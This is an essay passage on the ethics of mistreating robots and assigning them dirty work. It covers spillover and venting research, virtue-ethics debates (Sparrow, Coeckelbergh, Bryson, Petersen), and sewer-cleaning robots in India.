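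This gives some reason to doubt that hitting robots has a large effect on serious violence, but much less reason to rule out a small effect or an effect on milder behavior such as rudeness. Like people who hit robots, players of violent games attack humanlike figures that they know can't feel, often for thousands of hours, so an enormous effect would probably have been obvious. Flattery also points out that no ethics board would let researchers give people violent games for months and then see whether they assault someone, so the most worrying outcome is the hardest to study.

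Robots have bodies, so a boxer can throw a real punch at one, whereas a game player only presses a button. Flattery thinks this makes robots more like animals than like characters on a screen. That may be right for a humanoid that flinches, but physical contact can't be the only thing that matters, since people have punched heavy bags for generations without much worry about what it does to their character. If robots are worse than games, it is probably because they allow a real blow and also give a lifelike reaction, and neither games nor heavy bags do both.

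### Letting off steam

Some people hope instead that hitting a robot will make an angry person less likely to hit anyone else. Guingrich and Graziano describe proposals by the designer Michal Luria and colleagues for "cathartic objects". One is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it, and shakes harder with each new tool until they all fall out. Luria also suggested a humanlike bust that reacts as if in pain when people throw knives at it. The reactions are meant to make releasing anger more satisfying.

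Research on venting suggests that hitting a robot doesn't make people less aggressive, though it may well be satisfying. In the most relevant experiment, which Guingrich and Graziano cite, the psychologist Brad Bushman had someone insult the work of about 600 students in 2002. Some students then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and some didn't hit anything. Afterwards they could all blast the person who had insulted them with loud noise. The students who had thought about that person while hitting the bag were the angriest and most aggressive, and those who hadn't hit anything were the least aggressive.

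This is good evidence against selling a robot as a cure for anger, especially one that customers can dress as their boss, but weaker evidence that hitting robots makes people dangerous. The students were already angry, they hit the bag briefly, and the target of their aggression was the person who had provoked them. Guingrich and Graziano go too far when they write that bullying a chatbot "would only result in increased aggression toward other people", because none of the venting studies they cite for this claim tested it.

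### The boxing gym

Kant's argument barely applies to a machine like BotBoxer, which has no face and doesn't cry out, so a boxer who hits it probably has no moral reaction to suppress. Hitting a humanoid robot that winced and begged would be more likely to make the boxer treat people worse, and it wouldn't be better training.

Boxers already hit people in sparring, so if practice at hitting makes them treat others worse, sparring with a person should be at least as bad for them as sparring with a robot. Replacing some of those rounds with a robot could reduce the risk. But sparring with a person also teaches restraint, because the boxer has to notice when a partner is hurt, ease off, and face the same person in the changing room afterwards. Boxers don't get this practice with a robot that never needs mercy. A coach who worries about this could keep some light sparring between people, or have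 the robot stop the round when a boxer hits it after the bell.

Kim and McGill's results suggest caution with robots that act like friends. In another supplementary study, 202 people read about a smart mirror for home workouts. Those who read about its personal messages and encouragement supported harsh working conditions more than those who read about its accurate posture measurements (2.89 against 2.46 out of 7). A sparring robot that tells boxers it is proud of them might have a similar effect, even if nobody treats it badly.

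Shooting-range robots that shriek are a more serious worry than anything in an ordinary gym, because they could change how trainees respond to cries of pain. If mistreating robots does carry over to people, we should expect to see it here. But soldiers also learn when *not* to shoot, and no study described here measured how the shrieks affect them.

### Children who watch

Children are a different case, partly because they are less sure what a robot is. Guingrich and Graziano report that children aged five to seven believed their family's Google Home had thoughts and feelings. Sweeney's objection that people know robots can't suffer is therefore much weaker for a six-year-old watching from ringside.

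Children also copy adults. In a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura, whose theory Guingrich and Graziano draw on, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished copied the attack less. But the difference disappeared when the researchers offered rewards for showing what the adult had done, so the children who saw the punishment had learned the attack too.

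But the children in that experiment attacked a doll, which is roughly what such dolls are for. The experiment doesn't show that they would have attacked another child. A child who watches boxing training and then punches a bag at home has learned something fairly harmless. We would want to know whether the child also learns that it's fine to hit someone who is crying. A gym can make that less likely by using a robot that doesn't cry and by letting children see the boxers stop when a human partner is hurt.

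## What mistreating a robot shows about the person

Suppose someone studied robot owners for years and found that hitting robots had no effect on how they treated people. Many of us would still think badly of a man who spends his evenings making a robot scream. Kant's argument from effects can't explain that reaction, and if the robot has no feelings, its suffering can't explain it either.

We can remove the effects by imagining that the man has one evening left to live. He spends it alone in his garage, beating a lifelike robot dog that he owns. Nobody will find out, and he won't live long enough for the beating to make his conduct worse. If the beating is still wrong, it must be wrong because of what it shows about him.

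### Judging the person

*Virtue ethics* is a tradition of moral philosophy, going back to Aristotle, that puts character first. A virtue is a good character trait, such as kindness or courage, and a vice is a bad one, such as cruelty. Virtue ethicists judge an act by asking what sort of person would do it. They count feelings and fantasies as part of character, so they would call a man cruel if he longs to hurt people, even if fear of prison stops him from trying.

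In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) applies this to machines that feel nothing. He argues that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the enjoyment is enough to make the act vicious, even if the person never goes on to hurt anyone. Some of the viewers whom Yang and colleagues showed an upright robot similarly saw the bullying as a sign of the attacker's character.

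*Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, by Miyahara and Shimizu, separates two arguments that are easy to confuse. The *moral cultivation argument*, like Kant's, is that mistreating robots will make people worse. The *moral character argument* is that the mistreatment expresses a character that is already bad.

Some of the evidence that gave little support to spillover is more useful here. Even if people who verbally abuse robots are simply unpleasant to everything, and abusing robots doesn't make them worse, the insults are still a sign of what they are like.

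Beating a robot may be a sign of cruelty, but that alone isn't a reason to stop. If the beating only reveals cruelty that was already there, stopping hides the cruelty without making the person kinder. A virtue ethicist can answer that acting on a vice is worse than merely having it. Someone who secretly toasts a colleague's cancer diagnosis harms nobody, and the toast doesn't create the malice, but most people would say they shouldn't do it.

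### A dog, two butlers and an ex-partner

Sparrow relies on three imaginary cases. In the first, a robot dog looks much more like a real dog than Spot does, and it flinches, cowers and cries out. A man beats it, gets more and more enraged, and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow finds it hard not to see this as reprehensible, even if the man bought the robot for this purpose.

In the second case, a man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. He speaks politely to the white one and treats it gently. He orders the black one around, often swears at it, and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will call this racist as well as wrong.

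In the third case, your ex-partner builds a realistic robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks there would be something wrong with this even if you never learned about it. You would probably be upset if you did, but that can't fully explain what is wrong, because it would be odd to be so upset by something otherwise innocent.

These cases show different things about the person. Sparrow's explanation is about pleasure, but the man with the bat is furious. Someone who smashes a jammed printer in a rage has a bad temper, but we wouldn't usually call them cruel. The man would show cruelty only if the flinching and crying mattered to him, for instance if he hit harder when the dog cowered. The butlers' owner may not enjoy the beating at all. His racism shows in the fact that he beats only one butler, and nobody could infer it if he beat both. The ex-partner has one real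 person in mind, so the assault seems bad even if the ex-partner is gentle with everyone else.

All three cases rely on intuition, and Sparrow says the paper is mainly for readers who share his intuitions. A reader who sees nothing wrong with what the man does in his garage will find little in these cases to change their mind.

### Why kindness to a robot may not count

An owner might pat a robot dog every day, take it for "walks", give it "treats" and speak to it in a kind voice. Sparrow thinks this isn't real kindness and sees nothing in it to praise, even though it ought to be real kindness if beating the robot is real cruelty. He gives two reasons for treating the cases differently.

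One explanation is that virtue is precarious. There are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, just as there are more ways to be ill than healthy, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be fake than an apparent vice. Overlooking a vice also does more damage than overlooking a virtue, because a kind person whom nobody praises will probably go on being kind. We therefore demand more evidence of virtue than of vice, especially when an act fails. Even a hopeless attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopeless attempt to help makes us wonder whether the person was really trying. Cruelty can't hurt a robot and kindness can't help it, and Sparrow thinks this failure counts mainly against the kindness.

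The comparison with attempted murder doesn't fit the man in the garage. A bungling murderer is trying to kill someone, but the man knows that the dog can't feel, so he isn't trying to hurt anything. The comparison would fit someone who half believed that the robot could suffer and hit it for that reason. For everyone else, Sparrow has to rely on the claim that enjoying the *appearance* of suffering is itself cruel.

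His other argument rests on *practical wisdom*, which Aristotle held that every virtue requires. It means knowing what is worth doing and how to do it in the situation at hand. Kindness aims to make somebody's life better, and a practically wise person knows that patting a machine doesn't do that. Cruelty doesn't require practical wisdom, so someone can be cruel while ignoring what their victim is like.

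A woman who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs, and Sparrow counts that as evidence of a kind disposition. If she rescued a robot that anyone would have mistaken for a real dog, the rescue might well be virtuous. But he can't see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real ones. By the same reasoning, a boxer deserves no moral credit for thanking BotBoxer after a session, though the thanks do no harm.

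Miyahara and Shimizu similarly appeal to practical wisdom to argue against treating chatbots as people. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's language model LaMDA deserved to count as a person, partly because its output included a request that Google consider its well-being. A compassionate manager would take such a request from an employee seriously. Miyahara and Shimizu think it takes compassion too far to respond the same way to anything that produces the right sentences. Their argument depends on the assumption that the chatbot isn't sentient. It also doesn't make abuse acceptable, since declining a chatbot's request is different from enjoying its apparent distress.

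### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, rejects the asymmetry. He replies that if people condemn more readily than they praise, perhaps they should praise more. He also argues that vice, like virtue, requires knowledge. Someone who does harm without realising it may be ignorant or clumsy, but to be vicious they must know what they are doing and why it is bad.

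A more interesting argument of his is about training. Pilots gain real skills by practising in simulators. If virtue is like a skill, someone could practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later. They could do this knowing that the robot is a machine, so they wouldn't lack practical wisdom.

Sparrow can accept nearly all of this. He allows that people might become kind by practising on robots, and denies only that the practice is itself kindness. The analogy seems to support him, since a pilot in a simulator learns to fly but doesn't carry any passengers. But it also suggests that he dismisses the robot dog's owner too quickly. If a rough child pats the robot every day to prepare for a puppy, the effort is admirable, even though it does nothing for the robot.

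Coeckelbergh also worries that requiring true beliefs would rule out too much. Many people have false beliefs about their pets, and a woman who thinks her dog follows the news can still be kind to it. Sparrow could reply that the only belief that matters is whether the dog can benefit. But then the verdict depends on what the dog or robot is like inside, and virtue ethics was attractive because it seemed to avoid that question. Coeckelbergh adds that robot companies have a commercial interest in calling their products "friends", so people will disagree about what a robot really is. That disagreement matters for a machine that might feel, but much less for BotBoxer, which almost certainly doesn't.

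### Where people learn to hit

In his own version of virtue ethics, Coeckelbergh looks beyond the individual. He takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that people learn virtues within a *practice*, a shared activity with its own standards of excellence. When a child kicks a robot, Coeckelbergh asks what the child has learned at home, at school or at the football club. From the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu he takes the idea that society trains our bodies as well as our minds, mostly without anyone giving instructions. On this view, a kick is a movement someone learned where other people encouraged it or let it pass. A vice is therefore partly a failure of the group, and the group can help people unlearn it.

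We understand boxing better by looking at the whole practice than at one boxer in a single moment. A punch in a gym is part of a practice with a bell, rules about where punches may land, and a coach who tells people to stop. If the same boxer punches a robot waiter while friends cheer, that is a different practice. On a shooting range, we would want to know what the whole unit does when a target shrieks, because soldiers who cheer a good shot are learning something different from soldiers who imitate the shriek for laughs.

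Coeckelbergh doesn't mean to excuse individuals, but his approach explains less when someone acts alone. The man in the garage has no coach and no audience. Coeckelbergh could say that even he must have learned somewhere to swing a bat at a cowering animal. That may be true, but the man's enjoyment is a more obvious explanation of what is wrong with him.

### Why a robot and not a vending machine

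People often kick vending machines, and few of us think them cruel for it. A virtue ethicist who says that the fault in mistreating a robot lies in the person has to explain why kicking a robot is different from kicking a vending machine.

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, answer with a theory of *recognition*, which is about how people acknowledge each other as persons and come to see themselves through being acknowledged. A social robot appears to notice its users and responds to what they do, so they react with many of the habits and feelings they have around people, even though they know it is a machine. A vending machine prompts very little of this, so kicking one involves few of the dispositions that matter in dealing with people.

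Cappuccio and colleagues worry most about a sense of entitlement. A robot can treat anyone as its master, however unfit they are for authority, and it never questions them. They also describe a paradox in the idea of social robots, because makers encourage people both to respond to the robot as a companion and to use it as a disposable tool. Much of this is the moral cultivation argument again, since it predicts what owning such robots will do to people. Cappuccio and colleagues accept that there is little evidence about how this kind of corruption would develop.

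They are more convincing on particular cases. A worker whose job is to kick walking prototypes to test their balance may come to regard them as mere machines. Cappuccio and colleagues don't blame the worker, because the worker never had a social relationship with the robots and the job requires some detachment. They recommend much more care with a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain a beloved robot pet. The parents might even hold a funeral for it, since telling the child to stop caring about a machine would suppress a habit of affection worth keeping.

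Cappuccio and colleagues also compare two people who use lifelike sex robots in the same violent way. One collects the robots to brutalise them, and the other uses them in a supervised programme to overcome violent tendencies. They would judge these people differently. (Research on venting gives some reason to doubt that such a programme would work.) They don't think a rule can specify in advance which acts are vicious, and they prefer good examples to bans.

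The theory suggests that boxing robots should not pretend to have a relationship with the people who hit them. A robot that dodges and keeps score is close to the vending machine, but one that greets boxers by name and asks about their week before they hit it would bring in the social habits that a gym should keep out of boxing practice.

### What 146 people thought

Sparrow hadn't tested how many people share his sense of an asymmetry, though his audiences at conferences and seminars mostly seemed to. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment on it. The experiment used 40 short stories about people dealing with robots, at ten levels from least to most morally permissible. At the second-lowest level, a woman trips a cleaning robot on purpose and laughs when it falls. At a higher level, someone shares an umbrella with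 a robot that can't get wet. At the highest, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

The 146 participants, all US adults, each read four stories from a single level. They rated the person's virtues on 24 items and the permissibility of the behaviour on three. If Sparrow is right about how people judge, a graph of virtue against permissibility should fall steeply for bad acts and flatten for good ones. A cubic curve fitted best, and Wang and colleagues call it symmetrical. They concluded that people praise kindness to robots as much as they condemn cruelty.

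The curve is weak evidence for this. Every cubic is symmetrical around one point, but that point needn't be where acts change from bad to good. One axis of the graph is also unreliable, because answers to the three questions about permissibility were very inconsistent with each other. Their *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

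The virtue ratings are better evidence on their own. The scores that Wang and colleagues report average about 3.1 out of 10 for people in the least permissible stories and 7.9 for people in the most permissible, both 2.4 points from the middle of the scale. For the second least and second most permissible stories, the averages are about 3.7 and 8.3, so the raters' praise was, if anything, stronger than their blame.

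The stories don't separate how someone treats a robot from how they treat people. In one story of bad conduct, a supervisor ignores safety warnings and a faulty robot injures a worker. In one story of good conduct, a man gives away years of research on robot repair, which helps everyone who owns a robot. Some of the robots also cry or express gratitude, so readers may have imagined machines with feelings. Sparrow denies that kindness to a robot is real kindness, but his reason wouldn't apply to those machines.

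Even a better set of stories couldn't refute Sparrow's main claim, because it is about how we *ought* to judge. Tipping a vending machine wouldn't be generous even if most people called it generous. The ratings do count against his impression that the asymmetry is widely shared. That matters a little, because he has few other grounds for trusting the intuition he starts from.

### Four people who hit a robot

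Because the argument is about motive, two people can punch a robot in the same way and deserve different moral judgments. One way to find out a person's motive is to ask what they would miss if the robot were different.

An engineer who kicks a legged robot to test its balance could run the same test if the robot had no head and made no sound. The kick shows, at most, that she can ignore a stagger that looks like an animal's. If she also taunts the robot, she must have another reason, because taunting doesn't test anything, but that reason may be no worse than boredom.

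A boxer wants a target that moves, and may want it to have a head and body so that he can practise real combinations. He probably enjoys landing a clean punch, and perhaps imagines beating a particular rival. But wanting to win a fight is different from wanting someone to suffer, and a real opponent would have agreed to the fight. We should start to wonder about his character if he keeps punching after the bell because the robot is whimpering.

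Sparrow's argument best fits a third person, the customer who pays extra for the whimper and would feel cheated by a silent machine. Even then, one evening is only weak evidence of character. Sparrow (2017) points out in *Robots, rape, and representation* that character shows over long periods, in what people tend to do and feel. If someone makes a robot beg once, out of curiosity, and feels sick about it, that reaction is some evidence that they aren't cruel.

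The same paper describes a hypothetical passer-by who sneaks up on a police-training robot when it is not in use and shoots it to experience what killing is like. A trainee could fire an identical shot at the same robot and hear the same groan. A target that rang a bell instead of groaning would work just as well for the trainee, but it would disappoint the passer-by.

People can rarely apply this test to a stranger, so it works better when they apply it to themselves before buying a robot or turning on one of its settings.

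The fourth person chooses a robot because of who it looks like. He may hit it no harder than the boxer does, and may not care whether it cries out.

### Whom the robot resembles

If the butlers' owner had them repainted and went on beating whichever one was black, we would know that colour was his reason. If he instead kept beating the one that works in the kitchen, whatever its colour, he would be a brute but perhaps not a racist.

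Sparrow argues that someone who mistreats a black robot can't decide for himself that it is only a robot with black paint, because the meaning of an act, like the meaning of a word, depends on how a community understands it. A man may truthfully say that he desires a woman-shaped robot purely as a robot, but sex with it still represents sex with a woman, at least while people like him are a small minority. If the robot refuses and struggles while he continues, the act represents rape. Sparrow can't see why anyone would design or seek out those responses unless they were supposed to refer to the rape of a woman. He concludes that the act expresses contempt for women and reveals a serious flaw in anyone who enjoys it, whatever its effect on the number of real assaults.

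An act can have an ugly meaning even when nobody has a bad motive. Suppose a gym buys a black humanoid robot because the black ones were on sale. Sparrow cites evidence that people attribute race to robots based on surface colour, so a visitor who sees a line of white boxers waiting to hit the robot may be disturbed. That doesn't make the boxers racists. But if the visitor explains the problem and the gym won't buy a cheap cover for the robot, its refusal starts to reflect badly on it.

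A difficulty with this view is deciding what the community thinks. Sparrow considers both what most people conclude and what a well-informed representative would conclude, and the two can differ. Most visitors might see the black humanoid as just a machine, while someone who knew the history of racist caricature might not. Or a crowd that had seen only a misleading clip might find racism where an informed person would see none. The owner's motive doesn't depend on the audience, so it is usually a safer basis for judging him.

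Sparrow thinks that building a robot that can be raped for pleasure expresses much stronger contempt for women than a single use of it does, because building one takes a team, funding and long deliberation. He also objects to the obvious alternative, a realistic female robot that always consents, because it represents a woman who never refuses sex, which is itself a demeaning idea. He suggests making such robots look so much like machines that what people do with them represents only what people do with machines. Most boxing robots could also be made to look like machines without making the training less effective.

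### Actors, novelists and people who play violent games

If enjoying a representation of cruelty is a vice, the charge could extend to actors who play torturers, novelists who invent murders, and the millions of people who shoot human figures on a screen. Some critics think that fiction happens inside a "magic circle" where ordinary moral judgements don't apply. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, because art would be very hard to make if every thought in it counted as a real commitment. But we condemn racist representations, and he sees no good reason to exempt sexist ones. He also notices a double standard, since most societies object much less to fictional violence than to fictional sexual violence.

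Most of these people have innocent motives. An actor who plays a torturer wants the scene to work, and might have been just as happy to play the victim. A novelist may describe a murder so that readers feel how terrible it is. Most players of violent games are trying to win. But a player who abandons the mission and spends hours making one helpless character beg is acting much more like the man in the garage.

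It doesn't clear people who enjoy the violence itself, such as fans of very gory horror films. Sparrow thinks that someone who enjoys poring over rapes and murders in true-crime books may be vicious, which is a harsh view of people who read a popular genre. He acknowledges in his earlier paper that the philosopher Kershnar disagrees, arguing that enjoying immoral fantasies need not reflect badly on anyone.

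Kershnar's side has a good point, because many horror fans would be appalled to learn that the screams on the soundtrack came from a real victim. Unlike a cruel person's, their enjoyment depends on nobody getting hurt. Sparrow can still say there is something unattractive about enjoying even the image of suffering, but his claim that *only* a cruel person would enjoy torturing a robot is probably too strong.

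We could test the man in the garage the same way by telling him, partway through, that the robot dog can feel after all. If he drops the bat in horror, he was enjoying a nasty pretence, and "cruel" may be the wrong word for him. If he doesn't care and carries on, he was already cruel when he thought the dog felt nothing.

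## Dirty work and machines made to want it

Using a robot to clean toilets doesn't require cruelty. A facility manager who buys Hytron, the restroom robot, wants a clean toilet and gets no pleasure from imagining that the robot minds. If giving it this job is wrong, the fault must lie in the job, so the first question is why people find such work degrading.

### Why the work degrades people

Handling excrement isn't degrading in itself. Parents clean up after babies and most adults scrub their own toilets, and few feel degraded by it. Doing it for a living is worse because the job usually comes with hours of disgust, low pay, few other options, and contempt from people who would never do it.

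India's sewer workers face all of this in an extreme form. Indians call clearing human waste by hand *manual scavenging*, and who does it still depends largely on caste, a hereditary ranking that traditionally fixed people's occupations. According to DW, at least 77% of the country's 38,000 sewer and septic-tank workers are Dalits, the people at the bottom of the ranking, formerly called "untouchables". One worker told Popular Science that eight years of the job had caused fungal infections on both hands and legs, and that requests for protective gear had "fallen on deaf ears". The worker would not give a name because sewer workers had lost their jobs because of earlier press coverage.

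The work also kills people. India outlawed manual scavenging in 1993 and in 2013 banned employers from hiring anyone to do it. Odisha Diary's *332 Sanitation Worker Deaths Reported in 18 States, UTs* (2026) gives the official toll from hazardous sewer and septic-tank cleaning between January 2021 and June 2026, about five deaths a month. Bhoomi's *55 dead in five months* (2026) reports that a Dalit and Adivasi rights group found more than 55 deaths in five months of 2026, or about 11 a month. The periods differ, so this doesn't prove that the government is undercounting. But Outlook India's *India’s Sewer Death Crisis* (2026) points out that such deaths aren't officially counted as manual scavenging deaths, which presumably makes it easier to claim that the ban is working.

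None of this can degrade a machine without a mind. Hydrogen sulfide, which makes sewage smell of rotten eggs, may corrode a robot's metal parts, but the robot can't feel disgust at the smell. It earns no wages that an employer could withhold, and it has no preference for another career. People may despise it, but it can't feel ashamed or lose the chance of a better job, and it has no children who could face the same contempt at school.

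### Relief or insult

In 2016, three men died in a sewer in Kerala, in southern India. A newspaper photograph of one of them, with only his face showing above the manhole, shocked Vimal Govind, an engineering student. The South China Morning Post's *India sewer-cleaning robot aims to prevent Dalits from dying in manholes* describes the Bandicoot, the robot that Govind and three friends went on to build. It sucks up waste, breaks blockages with water jets and lifts out debris with a claw, and cameras help guide its arm.

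The company has since built a larger machine called G-Spider, which hangs from cables over a canal, uses cameras to find rubbish and lifts it into collection vehicles. Onmanorama's *Nearly two years after sanitation worker's death, AI robot takes over* (2026) reports that the city of Thiruvananthapuram installed it where a worker named Joy had died in 2024. Rani Kumari, whose partner died in a sewer, saw machines like these on display in Delhi. She told People's Archive of Rural India, in *'On how many fronts can I fight?'*, that her children would still have a father if the machines had come sooner.

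Someone might object that giving dirty work to machines confirms that it was always beneath a person, which is unkind to the people who still do it. Whether it is insulting depends largely on the reason. Replacing sewer cleaners because the work is too dangerous for people insults nobody, but saying that the sewer is too filthy for people insults those who have been cleaning it.

Both reasons apply in India. One of the Bandicoot's inventors calls manual scavenging a "death trap" and the country's biggest living example of caste discrimination. Onmanorama's *HLL to deploy 100 robotic scavengers in Maharashtra* (2026) reports that a state corporation for the development of "backward" classes is behind a recent order for 100 Bandicoots, so officials evidently see sewer cleaning as a problem of caste as well as safety.

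A robot can solve only the safety problem. A Dalit man who no longer has to climb into manholes is still a Dalit, and he may have lost his income. Protesters who want to end manual scavenging therefore demand retraining too, according to WRVO (2019), and the Bandicoot's makers say they hope to turn scavengers into robot operators. *The AI-Powered Robot Can Clean 12 Manholes in 8 Hours*, from the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, says that over 3,000 people have retrained to operate such robots. Even if they were all sewer and septic-tank workers, they would make up only about 8% of the 38,000 people in those jobs. Experts quoted by Tech Observer (2025) warn that without fair pay and a route into operating jobs, the robot could become another tool that leaves workers behind.

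In the sewers, relieving workers clearly matters more than the risk of insult, because people will otherwise go on dying. The case for restroom robots is weaker. Cleaning an office toilet is rarely fatal, and the job is degrading mostly because of the pay and the disrespect, which an employer could improve without buying a robot. Cleaners whom Hytron replaces are spared the disgust but lose their wages.

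### "Servants you own"

The word "robot" has been tied to worries about forced work from the start. Karel Čapek introduced it in *R.U.R.*, a play about artificial workers who rebel against their human masters. Brooks, in *The word “robot” has been hijacked. Twice*, dates the first performance to January 1921 in Prague. The word comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, and Čapek credited it to his brother Josef.

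Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks we should feel no such guilt about real robots. In the 1990s she worked on a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that didn't work at all, and passers-by kept telling her it would be unethical to unplug it. She told Molinsky in *The Robot Uprising* that her first attempts to write about this got little attention, so she tried a more provocative title.

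Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", not people you own. She argues that having servants is good provided no one is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. Human servants were always a moral problem because they had goals of their own, whereas a robot has only the goals people give it and can't mind being frustrated unless somebody programs it to. People can abuse a robot only as they can abuse a piano, by damaging it wastefully.

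Bryson thinks that treating robots as people does harm because it uses up time and affection that humans need, and lets companies and armies blame a machine for their own decisions. She also expects it to devalue real people. Kim and McGill's experiments give that prediction some support, since emotional machines led participants to see humans as less human.

The most demanding part of Bryson's argument is that manufacturers have a duty to make robots to which nobody owes anything. The robots should have mass-produced bodies and memories backed up elsewhere, so that no one would hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. In one story from Wang and colleagues' experiment, a woman ran into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm, and readers admired her. Bryson would presumably fault the robot's manufacturer.

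Bryson has since changed her mind about the title but not the argument. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) says she had assumed everyone would take for granted that humans can't be slaves. She now accepts that "you cannot use the term 'slave' without invoking its human history", and has dropped the line from her talks. She agrees that nobody should own a being that matters morally. Since people will own whatever they manufacture, she concludes that they shouldn't manufacture such beings. She considers Čapek's characters modified clones, which it would be wrong to own. The title of Bryson (2026), *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, shows that she still opposes granting artefacts legal personality.

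This rule works well for Hytron and the Bandicoot, but less well for machines whose moral status is in doubt, because manufacturers can't follow it if they can't tell whether they have already broken it.

### What owning servants does to the owner

Gregory Hampton, a literature scholar interviewed by Molinsky, expects that treating robots like slaves will have side effects for people even if the robots aren't conscious. The philosopher Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in the United States, on how it changed a woman who held him. She began as kind and tender-hearted, but under slavery's influence "the tender heart became stone".

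Navon thinks the woman's character suffered because she had to treat a human being as less than human and use force to keep him obedient. The owner of an obedient machine has to do neither. There is still a risk that people who get used to absolute command will come to expect it everywhere.

Navon's remedy comes from the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who told masters to feed their servants before themselves, never to disgrace or scream at them, and to listen to their complaints. Navon argues that owners of humanoid robots should say "please" and "thank you" to them, and that designers should make the robots object to abuse. But owners should keep thinking of the robot as a servant. Navon reasons that decent people hate the idea of holding a slave, so the label will keep reminding them that nobody is really there.

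The two halves of this advice conflict, because courtesy and complaints encourage the owner to see a person in the machine, which the label is supposed to prevent. The label might work for someone as scrupulous as Maimonides, but an owner who likes giving orders may enjoy it. Navon also relies on Kant's argument about cruelty to animals, but there is little evidence that the way people treat robots affects how they treat other people. Navon is also writing about humanoids that live and talk with people, whereas a restroom robot receives about as few personal commands from its owner as a dishwasher does.

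### The Person-o-Matic

Suppose a machine matters morally as much as any human, but its designers have made it love dirty work. Bryson would say they should never have built it. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that they may have done nothing wrong.

Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes an artificial person to order at the push of a button. He goes through the buttons in an order meant to make each hard to reject once we have accepted the ones before it:

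1. An ordinary human, built from synthetic DNA and grown in an artificial womb. This seems no worse than existing fertility treatments.
2. A robot with a mind like ours. Being made of metal shouldn't make a moral difference.
3. A person who dislikes tobacco, or who especially loves mathematics or sculpture. Parents already try to bring this about by education.
4. A person whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy.
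5. A person who takes great joy in clean laundry, or in a clean and efficient sewer.

The last button makes what may be called a *willing servant*. Petersen points out that the hydrogen sulfide in sewage is not unpleasant in itself. It smells bad to us because of how we evolved, just as sugar tastes good to us. A designer could make an artificial person who gets the pleasure from a well-run sewage plant that we get from a fine meal.

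This is a good answer to disgust, but disgust was only one reason the work was degrading for people. A machine that loved sewage and had full moral status could still be underpaid, unable to leave the job and despised by the neighbours. Of these problems, Petersen says the most about whether it could leave.

The usual objection is that nobody who is built to want a job has freely chosen it. Petersen replies that nobody chooses their basic desires. Natural selection might produce humans with a passion for clean sewers, and we wouldn't call them unfree. If the Person-o-Matic then made a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them, it would be strange to call the copy less free than the original.

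Petersen also denies that the makers treat the sewage-loving robot as a mere means to their ends, which Kant's ethics forbids. They benefit from its work, but it is pursuing its own ends too, as a shopkeeper does when selling someone bread. The robot must also be able to think about its desires and give them up, as Gandhi could refuse food. If it gave them up, forcing it to keep working would be slavery. Petersen thinks that even if everyone stopped wearing clothes, we would have to find some dirty ones for the laundry-loving robots to wash.

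*The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) relies on defining a slave as someone forced to work against their will. But many people would call a contented man a slave if his owner could sell him. Petersen partly avoids this objection by saying that nobody may own a person, whatever they are made of. A family could pay to have a robot nanny created, much as parents pay an obstetrician, but couldn't stop it from leaving.

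### A life of laundry

Someone might accept all this and still feel a life of laundry is a poor one to give anybody. John Stuart Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because the pleasures of thought and imagination are higher than those of sensation. Petersen answers that, by Mill's own test, the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who have tried both prefer. An artificial person might try laundry and Shakespeare and prefer laundry. It might also enjoy both, as people enjoy both dinner and the theatre.

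But suppose the laundry-lover's life really is worse than a sculptor's. Petersen asks whom the makers have wronged. If they had pressed the sculptor button, they would have made somebody else instead of the laundry-lover. The laundry-lover is glad to be alive, so it is hard to see how pressing its button made it worse off. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. It arises when an act seems wrong because of how someone's life turns out, but that person would never have existed without the act.

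Petersen admits that this reasoning can prove too much. In the fairy tale, the miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin, and without that promise she would never have married the king and had that child. By the same logic, the promise wrongs nobody as long as the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not exist, a result Petersen calls "surely counterintuitive".

Petersen therefore allows that it might be wrong to make the laundry-lover *instead of* the sculptor, since the world would contain less well-being. But the makers can press both buttons, which would add a happy life without replacing a better one. If that is wrong, he argues, the world gets slightly worse every time a dolphin is born, because dolphins have only simple pleasures.

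Accepting such additions leads to a different problem. To use invented numbers, suppose a sculptor's life is worth 90 points and a laundry-lover's 60. We start with ten sculptors and add ten laundry-lovers, which makes nobody worse off. Compare these 20 people with 20 others who each have 76 points. The second group is more equal and has slightly more total well-being, 1,520 points against 1,500, so it seems better. So 20 people at 76 points are no worse than the ten sculptors at 90. If we keep repeating these steps, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which is supposedly no worse than the one we started with. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a closely related result the *repugnant conclusion*. Petersen has no solution, and says that either answer about adding the happy fool has drastic consequences.

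He is less worried that willing servants would make us callous towards people who *don't* want to do our dirty work. He says that some people like haggis, and we don't conclude that everyone does. He would introduce willing servants cautiously and educate the public about them.

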